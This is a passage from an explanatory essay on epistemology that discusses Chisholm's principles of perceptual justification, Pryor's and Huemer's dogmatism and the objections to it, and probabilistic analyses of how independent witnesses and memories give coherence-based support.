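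Chisholm could also enlarge the basis. He later described a person's *evidence-base* as the combination of all the purely psychological properties she has at the time. Perhaps the woman's whole state of mind, including everything she believes and seems to remember, does necessarily make it evident to her that there is a cat. This is more promising, because any ground for doubt would show up somewhere in that state. But no one can take in her whole state of mind at once, so she cannot reason from it as a premise or offer it to a friend who asks for her justification.

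The smallest repair is to accept Alston's description of the system and change the definition of knowledge. Chisholm would keep his principles about beliefs such as "There is a cat on the roof" but give up the idea that people's knowledge of the world rests on their knowledge of their own minds.

### Pryor and Huemer

Other philosophers later openly defended the view that Alston had found in Chisholm's principles. It is a form of *direct realism*, which *Epistemology Notes* describes as the view that perception can justify beliefs about physical objects without inference. In "The Skeptic and the Dogmatist" (2000), James Pryor argued that when it looks to a woman as if there is a hand in front of her, she is thereby justified in believing that there is. She does not first need a reason to think that she is not dreaming, though evidence that she is dreaming would remove her justification. Pryor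 called this view dogmatism.

Pryor limited his principle to what experience itself presents. The woman's experience may present a cat on the roof, but not the fact that the cat is due at the vet on Monday. Michael Huemer's principle, defended in *Skepticism and the Veil of Perception* (2001), is wider. If something seems to a person to be so, she has at least some justification for believing it, as long as nothing counts against it. This covers memory and the truths of reason as well as the senses, so Huemer needs one principle where Chisholm had several.

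| | What gives the justification | Which propositions it covers |
|---|---|---|
| Chisholm, (B) and (C) | Believing that one perceives something, without ground for doubt | What one believes one perceives, with a higher grade for sensible characteristics |
| Pryor | A perceptual experience as of something being so | What the experience presents |
| Huemer | Its seeming to one that something is so | Whatever seems to be so, including what one seems to remember |

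Chisholm's version has a weakness that Pryor's avoids. Suppose a nervous man in a dark, silent room becomes convinced that he perceives a ghost, although he sees and hears nothing. Chisholm's principle appears to apply to him, since it mentions only his belief. Chisholm had in mind an unreflective experience that a person would naturally express by saying "I perceive that…", so he would probably have added the requirement that something appear to the man.

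Peter Markie's objection to Huemer is harder for all three. Two prospectors look at the same nugget, and it seems to each of them to be gold. One has learned over many years to recognise gold. The other is a beginner, and it seems to him to be gold only because he badly wants to be rich. Huemer can say that the beginner, who doesn't know that his wish is influencing him, is as justified as the expert. Many readers find this hard to accept. Someone who denies it will want to add that the person must have the relevant ability, as Sosa did when he compared three speckles with 48.

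Roger White raised a different difficulty in 2006. Suppose that before a woman looks at a wall, there is a 10 per cent chance that it is red and a 1 per cent chance that it is white with red lamps shining on it. Otherwise it will not look red. She looks, and it looks red. The first two possibilities remain, still in the ratio of ten to one, so the chance that the wall is red is now about 91 per cent, and the chance that the lamps are deceiving her has risen from 1 per cent to about 9 per cent. Since her experience has made the trick more likely, it cannot be what justifies her in believing that there is no trick. If she is justified in believing this, she must have had that justification before she looked.

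White took this to count against dogmatism. It does show that nobody can rule out a trick merely by noticing how the wall looks, but it is less clear that the woman's belief that the wall is red depends on a prior justification for ruling out the trick. She would have it either way, and Chisholm, like Pryor, could hold that the possibility of a trick matters only when she has reason to take it seriously.

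### What agreement adds

Coherence also has a role in Chisholm's principles. By (H), propositions that have only a presumption in their favour become beyond reasonable doubt because they support one another. Lewis had made a similar claim in 1946, when he compared memories to "relatively unreliable witnesses who independently tell the same story". In *Can we trust our memories?*, Olsson and Shogenji (2004) separate Lewis's claim that agreement among independent memories or testimonies makes what they agree on more probable from his claim that it does so only if each of them has some credibility of its own.

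Suppose that one of ten people committed a crime and that each is equally likely to have done it, so the probability that John did it is 0.1. Witnesses who have not spoken to one another each name one suspect. Each witness has a 0.2 probability of naming the culprit and an equal probability of naming each of the nine innocent people, which is 0.8/9, or about 0.089.

A witness is therefore 2.25 times as likely (0.2 ÷ 0.089) to name John if he is guilty as if he is innocent, so each witness who names him multiplies the odds of his guilt by 2.25. The odds start at 1 to 9. The first witness raises them to 2.25 to 9, a probability of 0.2, the second to about 5.06 to 9, or 0.36, and the third to about 11.39 to 9, or 0.56.

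Witnesses who guess at random name the culprit with probability 0.1 and each innocent person with probability 0.1. They multiply the odds by 1, so any number of them leaves John where he was. If witnesses are worse than random, each one who names John makes it less likely that he is guilty:

| Witnesses who name John | Each right with probability 0.2 | Each right with probability 0.1 | Each right with probability 0.05 |
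|---|---|---|---|
| None | 0.10 | 0.10 | 0.10 |
| 1 | 0.20 | 0.10 | 0.05 |
| 2 | 0.36 | 0.10 | 0.02 |
| 3 | 0.56 | 0.10 | 0.01 |
| 10 | 0.997 | 0.10 | Almost 0 |

Agreement between witnesses is much stronger evidence when there are many ways to be wrong. Suppose there are a thousand equally likely suspects, and each witness again names the culprit with probability 0.2. The probability that John did it is 0.2 if one witness names him, but about 0.98 if two do. Lewis had this in mind when he said that a false witness has a very large number of stories to choose from, so two false witnesses will hardly ever choose the same one.

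BonJour, when he was a coherentist, thought Lewis's example showed something Lewis had not noticed, that enough agreement among truly independent witnesses makes their story credible even when none of them has any credibility alone. Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Coherentist Theories of Epistemic Justification* sets out Huemer's 1997 proof that BonJour was wrong, which Olsson (2002) extended in *What Is the Problem of Coherence and Truth?* to witnesses who report different facts. The proof assumes *conditional independence*, which means that once it is settled whether John is guilty, what one witness says makes no difference to how likely the other is to name him. If neither witness alone changes the probability of John's guilt, then each report multiplies the odds by 1, so the two together also leave them unchanged.

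Huemer has since withdrawn the argument. In *Does Probability Theory Refute Coherentism?*, he explains that it depends on conditional independence, and that he came to doubt this is what coherentists mean by independence. Suppose the two witnesses are sisters who have not discussed the crime with each other. Their family members either all tell the truth or all lie, and the probability that they all tell the truth is 0.1. A liar names one of the wrong suspects at random. If one sister names John, the probability that he is guilty stays at 0.1. If both name him, it rises to 0.5, because two liars would probably have named different people.

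So reports that are worthless on their own can be valuable together. But the sisters' agreement matters only because we already know that members of their family are alike in honesty. That is information about how their reports relate to the truth, and a coherentist who relies on it must say where it comes from.

Olsson points out that agreement is also useless in the opposite case, where witnesses never make mistakes, because one witness is then enough. He requires what he calls partial reliability, meaning that a report makes its content more probable but not certain. Similarly, Bovens and Hartmann, in *Solving the Riddle of Coherence*, say that coherence raises our confidence, other things being equal, when information comes from independent and partially reliable sources.

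### The cat and the chimney pot

The woman's memories of the cat are reports of different facts, but the same reasoning applies to them. Suppose the probability that a cat has adopted this roof is 0.2. If one has, it is there nine days in ten, and if not, some cat is there one day in twenty. On a day when there is a cat, the woman gets the impression of one with probability 0.9. On a day when there is none, a bird or a shadow gives her the impression with probability 0.1. Before she looks, the probability of a cat today is 0.22. Today's glance alone would raise it to about 0.72. If she also remembers a cat on each of the last two days, and those memories are just as reliable, it rises to about 0.97, and the probability that a cat has adopted the roof rises from 0.2 to about 0.98.

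Even if Chisholm's fourth proposition gets all its support from the other three, it can support them in turn without counting any impression twice. What the woman remembers of yesterday makes it more likely that a cat has adopted the roof, and that makes it more likely that she is right about today. If her impressions of cats had nothing to do with cats, having them would not change any of these probabilities.

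But the calculation assumed that her mistakes on different days are unconnected. If a chimney pot on the roof looks like a cat, she may have made the same mistake three times, and her memories would add little support. Chisholm's principle (H) does not mention independence. He could reply that if she has no idea the chimney pot is there, she is justified in relying on her memories, since he held that justification depends on what a person has to go on. That is reasonable, but then (H) needs a condition about what she is justified in thinking about her sources.

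A more serious fault is that a presumption is too weak a starting point. Chisholm's own example of a bare presumption was that the Pope will be in Rome on October 5 five years from now. He held that withholding judgment about this is more reasonable than believing it. The proposition that the Pope will be in Rome on October 6 of that year also has a presumption in its favour. Neither proposition entails the other, and each tends to confirm the other, so they are concurrent. By (H), both are then beyond reasonable doubt, which means that believing them is *more* reasonable than withholding judgment, so Chisholm cannot hold both (H) and his verdict about the Pope.

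Olsson's work suggests a further problem for Chisholm's definition of a concurrent set. That definition closely resembles Lewis's definition of a *congruent* set of statements, in which each is more probable given all the others. Olsson describes a town in which all students and nobody else like parties, all people in their eighties and nobody else watch birds, and very few students are in their eighties. The statements that a murder suspect is a student, likes parties, is in his eighties and watches birds form a congruent set, because each is certain given the others. But the first two make the last two very unlikely. Chisholm's definition also compares each member with all the rest, so a similar example probably defeats it.

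Chisholm's principle is therefore too simple, although the idea behind it is sound. How much support the woman gets from agreement depends on how reliable, independent and numerous her memories are, and on how probable a cat was to begin with. A rule that gives every concurrent set the same grade cannot reflect this. According to a review of his book *Against Coherence* in Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews, Olsson later concluded more generally that a high degree of coherence cannot ensure a high probability of truth, and that more coherence does not in general make truth more likely, even other things being equal.

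### What justifies the principles?

Even if Chisholm had repaired all nine principles, one could still ask what justifies him in accepting them. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he presented them as fundamental truths about justification and did not derive them from logic or from facts about which beliefs are reliable. Plantinga calls them noncontingent, meaning that if they are true, they could not have been false. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy describes Chisholm's own view as unclear but suggests that he took them to be synthetic truths knowable a priori.

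That guess is hard to reconcile with his 1989 definitions, under which people know a proposition a priori only if it is an axiom or follows obviously from one, and an axiom is certain for everyone who accepts it. Chisholm accepted the old version of (B) and gave it up when he thought about cases like the yellow light. The new version is no more certain than the old one seemed, and he derived neither from anything certain. Instead, he compared each principle with examples and revised it when they disagreed. This method is reasonable, but it gives him much weaker justification for the principles than the girl has for thinking that all squares are rectangles.

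The woman at the window has probably never heard of any of this, but on James Van Cleve's view she doesn't need to. In a 1979 paper on Descartes, he distinguished between principles by which justification passes from one belief to another and principles by which a belief becomes justified in the first place. He argued that a principle of the second kind applies to anyone who satisfies its condition, whether or not they know the principle. Descartes could therefore be certain of what he clearly and distinctly perceived before he had proved that such perceptions are true, and could then use those certainties in the proof. In the same way, if (B) is true, the woman's belief is justified because she satisfies its condition.

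But Chisholm also wanted people to be able to discover, by reflection alone, whether their beliefs are justified. To do this, they would need to know the principles and be able to tell when their conditions hold. By 1982 he had a principle whose condition a person cannot always check by reflection, and according to Plantinga he called it only "quasi-epistemic" for that reason.

Chisholm later explained reasonableness in terms of intrinsic value. Plantinga objects that this tells us very little about why the principles are true. When I look at a tiger lily, it is better that I believe I see a tiger lily than that I believe I see a tiger, but it could be better in many ways. For example, the belief about the lily is true, and someone who believed they saw a tiger would probably be ill. Chisholm meant neither of these, and he did not say which kind of value he did mean.

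A natural alternative is that the principles are good because beliefs that satisfy them are usually true. Alston (1986), in *Epistemic Circularity*, examined what it would take to show this for perception. Suppose you believe there is a goldfinch outside the kitchen window, and I want to check. I can look for myself, but then I am relying on perception. If I set up a camera, somebody still has to look at the photographs. Even if ecology became exact enough to calculate where every goldfinch must be, scientists would have built it on observations. Successful predictions do not help either, because people have to look to see whether the predictions succeed.

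Alston did not think that this kind of circularity always ruins an argument. If perception is in fact reliable, and people can be justified in trusting it without first proving that it is, they can use what they perceive as evidence of its reliability. The argument would not persuade a sceptic, but the person who gives it would have good reasons for its conclusion. This defence works only if beliefs about goldfinches and cats can be justified before anyone has justified the principle that covers them, which is the feature Alston had found in Chisholm's principles in 1980.
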